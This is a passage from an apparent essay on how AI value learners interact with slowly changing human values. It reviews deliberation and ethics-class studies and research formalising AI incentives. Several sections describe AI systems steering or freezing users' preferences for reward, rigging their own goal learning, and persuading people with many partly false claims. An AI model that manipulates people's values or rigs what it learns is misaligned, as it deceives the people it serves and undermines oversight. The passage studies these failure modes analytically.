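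The mismatch gets worse if AI speeds up everything else. Over fifty years, replacement alone would raise support by about 30 points. If AI compressed fifty years of technical change into five, people would face the same new powers after a rise of only 3 points. Better medicine could slow moral change further. If longer lives meant that newcomers replaced only 0.75% of adults each year, a ten-point rise would take 33 years.

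Replacement is also an odd kind of moral growth, because nobody in the example has to change their mind. Older people keep their views, and younger people form many of theirs before the age of 18, when they have the least control over who influences them. This hardly fits a definition that requires the people who change to take part in the process and be able to turn back. Adult deliberation may still contribute, since children grow up hearing their parents argue, but then the values that change are not those of the people deliberating. A transplant service that questioned only its original panel could therefore miss most of the change in society.

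### What a weekend or a class can do

Perhaps adults change so little because they rarely get good information and a serious conversation with people who disagree with them. In September 2019, researchers gave both to 523 randomly selected American voters over a long weekend at a Dallas hotel. At the event, called America in One Room, participants discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They received balanced briefing papers, questioned experts and talked in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same surveys.

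Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, looked at 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats had been sharply opposed. After a weekend of deliberation, the parties had moved significantly closer on 20 of them, while the control group hardly moved. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution.

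Ten months later the participants had moved much of the way back to their earlier opinions, and the remaining effect disappeared when the researchers compared them with the control group. But shortly before the 2020 election, a year after the weekend, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement, and they note that the other party could benefit in a different election. The result suggests that deliberation can affect what people do long after they have dropped the opinions they formed during it, though a preference between candidates is not evidence of moral growth.

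Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversion is a problem for public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. A value learner has a harder choice about when to ask. On the Sunday afternoon it would record considered views that had largely faded by the following summer, and in July it would record the views participants had returned to in the middle of a bitter election campaign. The July answers are more recent, but it's hard to see why that should make them a better guide to anyone's values.

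In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer also tested what a single class can do. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. About a week later the researchers asked the students for their opinions. They also collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants.

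In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report repeating the experiment with other students. Every teaching assistant who taught the meat class in the first study was a vegetarian, so the second study included assistants who ate meat. They also describe a similar study in which Jalil and co-authors followed 215 students in ten economics classes. Half of the classes heard about the effects of meat on the climate and health, and the other half, the control group, heard about economic inequality.

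| | Students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical | Purchases that contained meat | How long the drop in purchases lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First Riverside study** | 43%, against 29% in the control group | 52% before, 45% after | At least several weeks |
| **Second Riverside study** | 37% before, 54% after | 51% before, 42% after | Unknown beyond about two months, because the pandemic stopped the follow-up |
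| **Jalil and co-authors** | – | 58% before, 54% after | Purchases were roughly back at their old level by the end of the academic year |

The Riverside purchase figures cover only purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. The comparison groups in both Riverside studies kept buying as much meat as before.

These are impressive results for less than an hour of teaching, and Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases would not change. He knew that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do but report eating about as much of it. The students' opinions also matched their purchases poorly, with a correlation of only −0.13 in the first study between thinking that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat. Some students apparently bought less meat without condemning it, while others condemned it and kept buying it. A value learner that relied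 on stated opinions would therefore misjudge many students, and it couldn't work out from receipts alone why anyone had cut down.

Some evidence points the other way. The first study also gave students $10 meal vouchers. In each group, 10% of those who used them chose a meal without meat, so the class had no visible effect on that choice. Students who read the argument for giving money to charity were less inclined to give up luxuries than those who read about meat.

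None of these studies has shown that a moral opinion formed through brief deliberation lasts for a year. The purchases are better evidence of real change than the opinions, but the researchers at Riverside could follow them only for weeks or months. A weekend or a class is also a short time, whereas the farmer who nursed his sow had a whole winter. No one has tested the effect of an experience like his.

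### What people lose by waiting

Waiting for people's moral growth delays some benefits, but not all. An AI can help to cure malaria before anyone settles whether pigs matter, and a system that repeatedly elicits people's values can work on agreed aims between rounds. The long reflection would delay more of these benefits.

Where a benefit does depend on a change of values, the wait can be terrible for those who have no say in it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, the industry would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. If that reduction came 17 years late, about 4.4 billion more animals would be raised and killed, while the people who took so long to change their minds would lose very little.

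Acting too early can do more harm than waiting if the action is irreversible. For example, a decision based on today's values that spoiled a tenth of the next thousand years would lose the equivalent of a hundred good years. Even if each year of waiting counts as completely lost, a 17-year delay is worthwhile if it makes the mistake at least 17 percentage points less likely. A two-year delay has to reduce the risk by only 2 points. But values hardly change in two years, so a short delay would have to help in a quicker way, such as by giving people time to spot a factual error.

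This is an argument for delaying only irreversible decisions. One of Christiano's largest worries about AI systems that reliably obey their owners is that people will use them to lock in a poor view. He is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible, though he admits that this is paternalistic.

People who wait can also lose influence to people who don't. Say two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% a year while the other, still deliberating, grows by 5%. After 17 years, the slower group's share has fallen from a half to just under a third. If AI allowed the faster group to grow by 50% a year, the slower group's share would fall to about 0.2% over the same period, leaving it with little influence even if deliberation had given it excellent values.

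Armstrong argues that people also lose something even if they never stop to deliberate, because values that keep changing are inevitably less efficient to serve than fixed ones. An AI might build a specialized factory that makes 10 units a year of what people now want and is useless for anything else, or an adaptable one that makes 8 units a year of whatever they want. The adaptable factory is better only if there is more than a 20% chance that people will want something different. Since adults so rarely change permanently, an AI that considered only expected output would usually build the specialized one.

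Armstrong concludes that there would have to be strong positive pressure for values to keep changing, not just the possibility of change. He compares this to what he calls a *gratification*, a preference about how one achieves something, such as wanting to win a game by a clever move. People might accept some inefficiency to keep learning morally, just as the player accepts a greater risk of losing, but a rival who doesn't care about moral learning will not.

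### Letting AIs compete while people think

Christiano proposes to address the loss of influence by having AI systems do the competing. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who both want to work out what they value. They could agree to pause their competition, but the pause would have to cover economic development as well as war, because growth now gives one of them an advantage later. So he would rather *decouple* competition from deliberation. Each person's AI would make money, fight if it had to, and keep its owner safe. Alice and Bob would take as long as they need to deliberate, and then each would tell their AI what to do with the influence it has gathered.

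To some extent, people can already compete now and plan to think later. But years of competition change them, so the person who eventually does the thinking is different from the one who planned to. If AIs did nearly all of the competing, people could ignore the competition and stay closer to who they wanted to be.

Christiano thinks explosive economic growth is likely within 50 to 100 years, and perhaps much sooner, but he expects many people to go on living recognizable lives in the meantime. They would talk, refine their norms, bring up children and make small changes to their own nature, perhaps faster than earlier generations did, but always slowly enough to avoid becoming disoriented. If this worked, taking 17 years to shift moral views by ten points would not be much of a problem.

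It works only if the AIs do what their owners want. If they don't, Alice's best way to keep up with Bob may be to empower systems that are good at competing and that eventually compete with her too. Society's eventual goals would then depend on what the most capable systems happen to pursue.

Christiano concedes that even obedient AIs would leave serious problems, and he finds persuasion the hardest. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't. But each also has a motive to mislead the other, and becoming smarter sooner would help them do it, so they have a reason to abandon the slow pace of deliberation. More persuasive AI systems would add to the pressure. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they could not learn much from each other, and either might come back as an enemy. They could also agree early not to manipulate each other.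 Christiano has no clean solution and expects the result to be messy.

Slow talks are also a problem when power is shifting quickly. At the start, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will win, so both would gladly promise to treat the loser well. If the talks last 17 years, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and the winner no longer has the same reason to promise. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid learning who is winning. Or they could agree to divide everything later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have decided if they had never found out. He calls such ideas pretty weird. The second idea uses simulated reflection because real deliberation would take too long.

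People with large advertising budgets, or whose positions sound best in a shouting match, might also resist decoupling because they would lose an advantage. Decoupling would remove the check that competition places on communities that reason badly. Christiano would like to keep some of this check in harmless forms, such as states competing to be good places to live.

Wei Dai doubted that people could deliberate well without competition. He argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift like fashions, since people choose their beliefs partly to signal group membership. He added that new technology can also upset good habits without anyone intending it, citing cable news and social media.

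Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. He said that violence or insecure property plays an essential part in many of the scenarios where societies do slide back, and his proposal is meant to remove both. Dai admitted that he could not prove a permanent decline, but he described people he knew, on both sides of American politics, whose reasoning had recently become much worse. He guessed that the loss from bad deliberation would be more than 50%, while Christiano guessed about 20%, and he asked why Christiano was so confident that nearly everyone would eventually give up their bad ideas.

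The survey evidence is a reason to take Dai's question seriously. If adults rarely change their minds permanently, a society may not recover from a bad idea until their children take over, and those children will have grown up surrounded by it. But Kiley and Vaisey followed Americans for four years, in a society with plenty of competition, and nobody knows how people would behave after a century of safety and leisure.

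### How fast simulated reflection is once someone checks it

A computer might simulate several centuries of thought in an afternoon. People would then have to decide whether to act on the result, and the time this takes depends on what would convince them.

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. If a program had told Condorcet that his views on women and on slavery were inconsistent, he could have confirmed it within an hour. Similarly, the pig farmer could accept the vet's evidence as soon as he understood it. In such cases simulated reflection could save decades.

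A prediction about what people will come to value is much harder to check. Suppose an AI predicts that support for a ban on pig crates will rise by ten points in 17 years. Anyone who waits to check it has saved no time over letting people deliberate. The AI could first build a record of shorter-term predictions, but generational replacement moves opinion by about 3 points in five years, and success at forecasting such small changes is weak evidence that the AI can predict the next three centuries.

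A quicker test would be to train a system only on texts written before 1780 and have it predict what people would later think of slavery. But developers know the answer, so they might adjust the system until it gave the right one. If Brown is right that abolition was not inevitable, a good system could also fail, because it might correctly predict that slavery would probably survive. And the test would only show whether the system can predict what people actually came to think, whereas simulated reflection is supposed to predict what they would think under ideal conditions, which have never existed.

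Developers could instead present the AI's conclusion and its reasons to a few hundred people over a weekend and ask them again ten months later, which would take about a year in all. If most of them accepted the conclusion and still held it at the end, that would be real evidence in its favour. If they went back to their old views, the result would be hard to interpret, because the prediction might be wrong or it might be right about people who are not yet adults. So much moral change comes from younger generations replacing older ones that many of those who would hold the predicted view in 2060 are now children or have not been born, so developers can't ask them.

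Simulated reflection is much faster than real deliberation when people can recognize a good answer more quickly than they could find it. When they can't, they have to spend years checking the answer or act on it unchecked, which is riskiest when the action is irreversible. A prediction that people will regret an irreversible action is more useful, because they can postpone the action without first checking the prediction.

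## Why an AI that serves changing values may steer or freeze them

People may take decades to change their minds, and a value learner keeps acting in their world during that time. Its actions can affect what they come to value next. Even an AI that pursues exactly the goal its designers gave it may have a reason to interfere with how their values change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that helps a player make soup in a video game. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the player comes to enjoy whichever delivery job she does. At first she likes delivering only plates. If the designers reward the robot for how much she enjoys each moment, it has a reason to get her to like onions, because each soup gives her more onions than plates to deliver. It can block the plates until she gives up and fetches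 onions instead. But if the designers reward it according to her original tastes, it has a reason to keep her from trying onions. When she is near one and could easily carry it back, the robot gets in her way, because she might start to like delivering them.

The robot steers her values under one reward and freezes them under the other, although its designers meant it to serve her in both cases.

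Asking her again from time to time would let the robot follow her new tastes, but it can also give an AI that plans past the next update a reason to prevent the change. Suppose the software that ranks kidney patients achieves 10 points a year by the values people hold today, and the service will ask people again in five years. If their values have changed by then, the software will follow the new ones and achieve only 4 points a year by today's. Over twenty years that makes 5 × 10 + 15 × 4 = 110 points, against 200 if people's values stay the same. An AI that plans twenty years ahead by today's values would therefore gain 90 points by preventing the change. A program that only ranks patients can't do much about it, but a more capable one might influence what the public hears about transplants or how the service words its questions.

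### A model in which the AI can change its judge

AI researchers usually describe such problems with a *Markov decision process*, in which an AI takes actions, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

*M* = (*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*)

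*S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of states of mind a person can be in, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from *θ* to *θ*′. *R*(*θ*; *s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score she gives that step in state of mind *θ*.

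Because *T* covers the person as well as the world, the AI's actions can change the person who scores them. That person can also score the same step differently in different states of mind, so the designers have to decide which of those scores to add up.

For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round an AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or show him none, which leaves him as he is or returns him to normal. His scores depend on his state of mind when the AI acts:

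| | AI shows him none | AI shows him some |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he is now** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give the AI. For three rounds, starting with Bob as he is now, they work out as follows:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Bob as he is in each round | Always show (100 points, against 30 for never showing) | Rewards steering |
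| **Final reward** | Bob as he is at the end | Always show (300, against 30) | Rewards steering even more |
| **Initial reward** | Bob as he is at the start | Never show (30, against −300 for always showing) | Can freeze values |
| **Natural shifts reward** | Bob as he would have been in each round without the AI | Never show (30, against −300) | Can still cause harmful changes |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Bob as he is in each round, but the AI may not alter how his values develop | Never show | Often allows only inaction |
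| **Myopic reward** | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | Never show | Ignores later costs |
| **Privileged reward** | The version of Bob that the designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose it |
| **ParetoUD** | Every version of Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Never show | Often allows only inaction |

Under real-time reward, never showing Bob anything earns 10 points a round. Always showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points in the first round and earns 100 in each later one. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two rounds (20 to 0), but showing him the theories scores higher over three (100 to 30), and the gap grows with every round after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, no randomness and an irreversible change. In these cases, an AI that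 plans far enough ahead will change the person if their average score afterward can exceed the best average possible without the change.

The AI may influence someone's values even if nobody wants it to. In another of their examples, a person in one state of mind gives the AI 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. In a second state of mind, she gives it 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states. But if she starts in the first, leaving her alone for three rounds earns only 15 points. Influencing her for two rounds and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence moves her into the second state.

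Final reward strengthens the incentive to steer. The AI would recruit Bob even if there were only one round, because as a conspiracy theorist he would give it 100 points, compared with 10 if it left him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them. They think the similarity may help explain why chatbots flatter people, although the comparison depends on several simplifying assumptions.

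### Where re-elicitation fits

Under initial reward, the AI keeps following the values Bob had when they met. This protects him if they met before he became a conspiracy theorist, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if they met afterwards. If he later stopped believing the theories by chance, the AI would lead him back to them.

An AI that follows a person's initial values can also push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial values encourages him to write poetry, and it keeps encouraging him after he becomes miserable and wants to stop.

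Re-elicitation most resembles initial reward, except that the starting point moves forward each round. Carroll and colleagues analyse a version in an appendix, in which the AI plans by the person's current values, acts, and then plans again by the values the person then has. Derek does better under this version. The AI still pushes him into poetry, but it stops once he hates it.

Asking Bob the conspiracy theorist again what he wants doesn't help him. Each time the AI asks, he wants more conspiracy theories, so it supplies them and he stays as he is. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not undo this kind of lock-in, because the person may repeat that he wants to stay the same. Asking again helps only with changes that people come to regret. If a developer also rewarded the AI for how satisfied people were each time it asked, the system would move towards real-time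 reward and gain an incentive to steer people's values.

Carroll and colleagues class Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a form of simulated reflection, as a privileged reward because it scores everything by one set of values that its designers consider correct. They warn that an AI pursuing fixed values can still move people away from those values, as it did with Derek.

They conclude that all eight objectives have serious flaws. Some lead to influence that people would probably object to, and others are so cautious that the AI often has to do nothing. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But people's earlier and later selves often disagree more than that, and then one of them can veto almost anything.

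A cleverer formula might not help. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the AI recruit Bob, and no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. The designers would need something from outside the model, such as a standard of legitimate change.

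The cases and their numbers are invented, so they show how each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what people value and how its actions will change those values. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it.

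### Taking away the reason to rig the answers

Designers could try to stop the AI from gaining reward by influencing what it learns, instead of looking for a better objective. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the goal that parent names. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If she already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she will ask her mother, and so choose her goal rather than learn it.

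Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning *riggable*. It is *unriggable* if the goal that the learner expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever it does:

E[*R* | *π*] is the same for every policy *π*

Here *R* is the goal the AI learns and *π* is its way of behaving. Suppose the child thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent she asks, she expects an even chance of each career, so she can't push the result towards banking. An AI that could predict people's answers better would be like the child who knows her parents' views, and could rig the same procedure.

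Unriggable learning still allows some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an AI that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, the chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

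They therefore define a stricter condition, *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI's behaviour cannot change. For example, if the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals their shared answer. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and if the range of possible worlds is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one.

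To build an uninfluenceable learning process, the designers must specify which goal would be correct in each possible world. That is manageable when the AI is learning what somebody meant yesterday. But what people will value in 2035 depends partly on what the AI does before then, so there is not yet any fact about it that the AI cannot influence. If an AI learns its goal from the answers people actually give later, and its actions affect those people, its learning process cannot be strictly uninfluenceable.

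The designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal as what people *would* say in 2035 if the AI did nothing until then. The AI would then gain nothing by persuading anyone, but it would be following a prediction about imaginary people, which re-elicitation was supposed to prevent. It would also ignore real people who had changed their minds for good reasons, if the AI had played any part in the change.

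Even with the reason to rig the answers removed, an AI could still change people's values by accident. After five years, people might care less about how long patients have waited simply because they had got used to the transplant software's rankings.

### Planning only as far as the next round

A simpler idea is to make the AI ignore everything that happens after the next round of questions. In the transplant example, it would then count 50 points over five years whether or not people were about to change, so it would gain nothing by preventing the change. Similarly, an AI that planned only two rounds ahead would leave Bob alone.

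An AI could still do a lot of steering in five years. If it were scored on people's satisfaction throughout that time, it could change someone's values in the first week and benefit for the rest of the period. So the designers would also have to score the whole period by the values people had at its start.

An AI that plans only for the short term also overlooks long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets people to click today but makes them trust the service less tomorrow. An AI that considers only today's clicks will choose clickbait. Planning further ahead may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube explored it. An AI that ignored everything after the next round would have no reason to save anything people might need later, including resources they would want if their values changed.

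There may be no safe planning horizon for the AI. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, influencing the person is the best policy if the AI plans between 6 and 15 rounds ahead, but not if it plans fewer or more. Planning further ahead can remove the incentive for one kind of influence and make another worthwhile. Designers would need to know how long each kind takes to work and when its drawbacks appear.

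Developers would also need to check what the AI's measure of success includes. Around 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system picked one video at a time, but its measure included everything the user watched afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if such a system is repeatedly retrained on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up choosing as if it had planned the whole sequence. Re-elicitation also involves repeated retraining. A system trained to predict how satisfied people would be over several rounds could therefore acquire the long-term incentives its developers thought they had removed.

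Even a truly short-sighted AI can change people by accident. It has no reason to prevent this, and it would not count any harm that appeared after the next round.

### Ignoring effects that run through people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting an AI plan far ahead but removing certain effects from its calculations. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by deliberate action. People's preferences and political beliefs are typical examples.

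An action *a* can raise the AI's total reward *U* by changing the ordinary world, *S*, or by changing people's preferences, *Z*:

*a* → *S* → *U*

*a* → *Z* → *U*

Farquhar and colleagues train the AI to count only the effects that do not pass through *Z*. It works out what people's preferences would have been if it had taken some default action, *ā*, and scores its real action as if they still had those preferences:

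score(*a*) = *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ̄)

where *Z*ₐ̄ stands for people's preferences under the default. If the default is to show Bob nothing, he would have stayed as he is. Showing him conspiracy theories for three rounds then scores −300, and showing him none scores 30. The enthusiasm he would feel as a conspiracy theorist earns the AI nothing, so it has no reason to produce it.

This requires a causal model good enough to separate the two paths. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot in general measure path-specific effects, so the developers would have to rely on the model. They would also have to choose the default. "Do nothing" is a clear default for a system that nobody uses yet. After people have lived with AI for thirty years, it is much harder to say what they would value without it, and nobody could check by asking them.

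The method makes the AI indifferent to people's values, so the AI doesn't try to leave them alone and may still change them systematically as a side effect of something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, that the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be harmful. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in exactly the right spots but stays shut even when used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others influence them in different directions. Proving that something is stable remains an open problem. Carroll and colleagues say that the simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' paper suggests many real settings are not stable.

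Derek's case shows another gap in path-specific objectives. Without the AI, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the AI judges its actions by that ambition and encourages him. It ignores his actual misery because that misery comes from a change in his preferences. Asking him again what he wants would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to combine path-specific objectives with re-elicitation.

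The combination still lets accidental shifts accumulate. Suppose the transplant software unintentionally moves public opinion by one point in each five-year round, always in the same direction, and the service treats each new set of answers as its starting point. After fifty years, opinion has moved ten points, even though the software had no incentive to move it. To detect this, the service would have to keep comparing people's opinions with an estimate of what they would have been without the software, and that estimate would become less reliable every year.

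### Governing how values develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think designers should take responsibility for how AI changes people's values instead of treating the changes as a side effect. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and that people partly construct them through what they do and the tools they use. Questions also help construct preferences. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. On this view, asking people about their values again influences those values, even when the questions are carefully neutral.

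Kanwal and Tran therefore separate the AI's actions from the way it presents information and asks questions, which designers and institutions can control. The AI may try to improve people's lives, but only within five constraints:

- It should not increase conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment.
- The person should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
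- The AI should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she values, it should keep her options open.

Their limit on influence covers accidents as well as deliberate steering. It compares a person's expected preferences in each round with what they would be under some baseline, and adds up the differences:

*J* = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ ≤ *B*

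Each Δ is the gap in one round, and *B* is the total the designers allow. They also cap the gap in any single round. Both limits apply whether or not the AI meant to change the person. If a man would give animals a weight of 40 out of 100 without the AI, but gives them 41, 43 and 46 in three successive rounds with it, the gaps are 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. That total is within the limit if *B* is 12, but the third gap would exceed a single-round cap of 5.

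The formula's limit restrains moral growth more than it restrains fads, because lasting changes use up the allowance faster than passing ones. If the man learns something from the AI that permanently moves him by one point, the gap of 1 recurs in every round. He would pass a total of 12 in the thirteenth round even if the lesson was true and he was glad to have learned it. Designers could choose a baseline that already includes good influences. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor, for example, but somebody would have to decide which tutor.

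The limit also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran recognize that how people would develop without intervention is a poor standard when their lives already involve addiction, violence or discrimination, and that an AI might have to intervene to protect their agency. Retrospective endorsement doesn't settle which changes are good either, since manipulated people can give it too. The constraint on factual error makes manipulation harder, but Kanwal and Tran deliberately exclude moral disagreements from it, and a manipulator can still influence people a lot using only true facts.

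One could object that governing how people's values develop also influences those values, perhaps more powerfully than showing Bob a few videos. Kanwal and Tran reply that AI systems influence people's preferences anyway, so designers can only choose whether to do it openly. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes an AI could stay neutral. Limits are also less intrusive than targets, since a rule against values changing too quickly still lets people decide what their values become.

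But a limit on AI influence can also keep people's values from changing. If campaigners against the slave trade had used an AI to write and distribute their pamphlets in the 1780s, a limit might have slowed them as much as it slowed a campaign to defend the trade with carefully selected facts. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs further judgements about which changes count as improvements, and they don't specify the baseline or the size of each limit.

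A developer could let the public revise the limits on how much values may change in each round, but by then the AI would already have influenced the people deciding. Fixing the limits in advance would keep the AI from affecting the limits, but it would hold later generations to one company's view of what they should be.

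## How AI use changes the people whose values it learns

Anyone who wants to limit an AI's influence on people's values has to know how large that influence is. Several experiments published in 2026 measured it by having people talk to chatbots instructed to change their minds. For a system that learns people's values by surveying them every few years, how long a shift lasts matters more than its immediate size, because the system won't record a shift that has faded by the next survey.

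### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only opinion change beyond that group's as persuasion. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

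The debaters among the human persuaders included four world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved people, in points | How much further the AI moved people |
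|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Professional fundraisers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

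The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also very bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

Conversations with AI mix learning with influence that people might not approve of if they understood it. A pig farmer who changed his mind after listening to a vet could look back at the evidence and still approve of how he had changed it. Someone who learned that she had been given 37 claims in 15 minutes, some of them false, might reasonably want to reconsider her new view.

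### What is left months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Effects on behaviour faded too. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect. They had not published a plan for these follow-ups beforehand, but the pattern is consistent with most adults having settled views that a conversation shifts only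 temporarily.

A transplant service that asks its questions every five years therefore has little to fear from any single conversation. But people who use AI talk to it again and again. Suppose the effect fades by the same proportion each month. To get from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, it has to lose about 17% a month. Now suppose a woman has one conversation a month with an AI that always leans the same way, and each one moves her by only 3 points. The effects build up until, just before each new conversation, she is about 14 points from where she would otherwise be:

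3 × 0.83 ÷ (1 − 0.83) ≈ 14

Nobody knows whether effects add up like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research. Later conversations might mostly repeat what she has already heard. But if the effects do add up, a weak influence that never stops would matter far more for value learning than a strong one that happens once.

Recent persuasion can also affect the answers, however long the service waits between rounds. If a tenth of the people it questions talked to a persuasive AI the day before, and each moved by 12.9 points in the same direction, the average answer would be off by 1.3 points. The effect on each person would soon fade, but the next round would include other people who had just talked to such an AI.

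### Shifts in moral judgment

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One reasoned from moral rules, such as not sacrificing an innocent person, and the other reasoned from what would produce the best overall results. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then judged each dilemma alone.

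In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would make things better overall, and in the other half a similar act would not. Someone who rejects the harm in both halves is probably following a rule, while someone who rejects it only when it wouldn't make things better overall is probably weighing results. The researchers used these patterns to calculate a separate score for each tendency.

The first experiment followed 124 people in two groups, which had nearly identical scores a week before they talked to the chatbots. Right after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on following rules, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on weighing results. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

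Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay, but "slight" seems too mild, since one gap had shrunk by about 40% and the other by a quarter. If both kept shrinking at the same rate, less than a tenth of either would remain after four months. The shrinking may well slow down, but the experiment ended too early to show whether it does. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of each chatbot from the effect of thinking about the dilemmas again.

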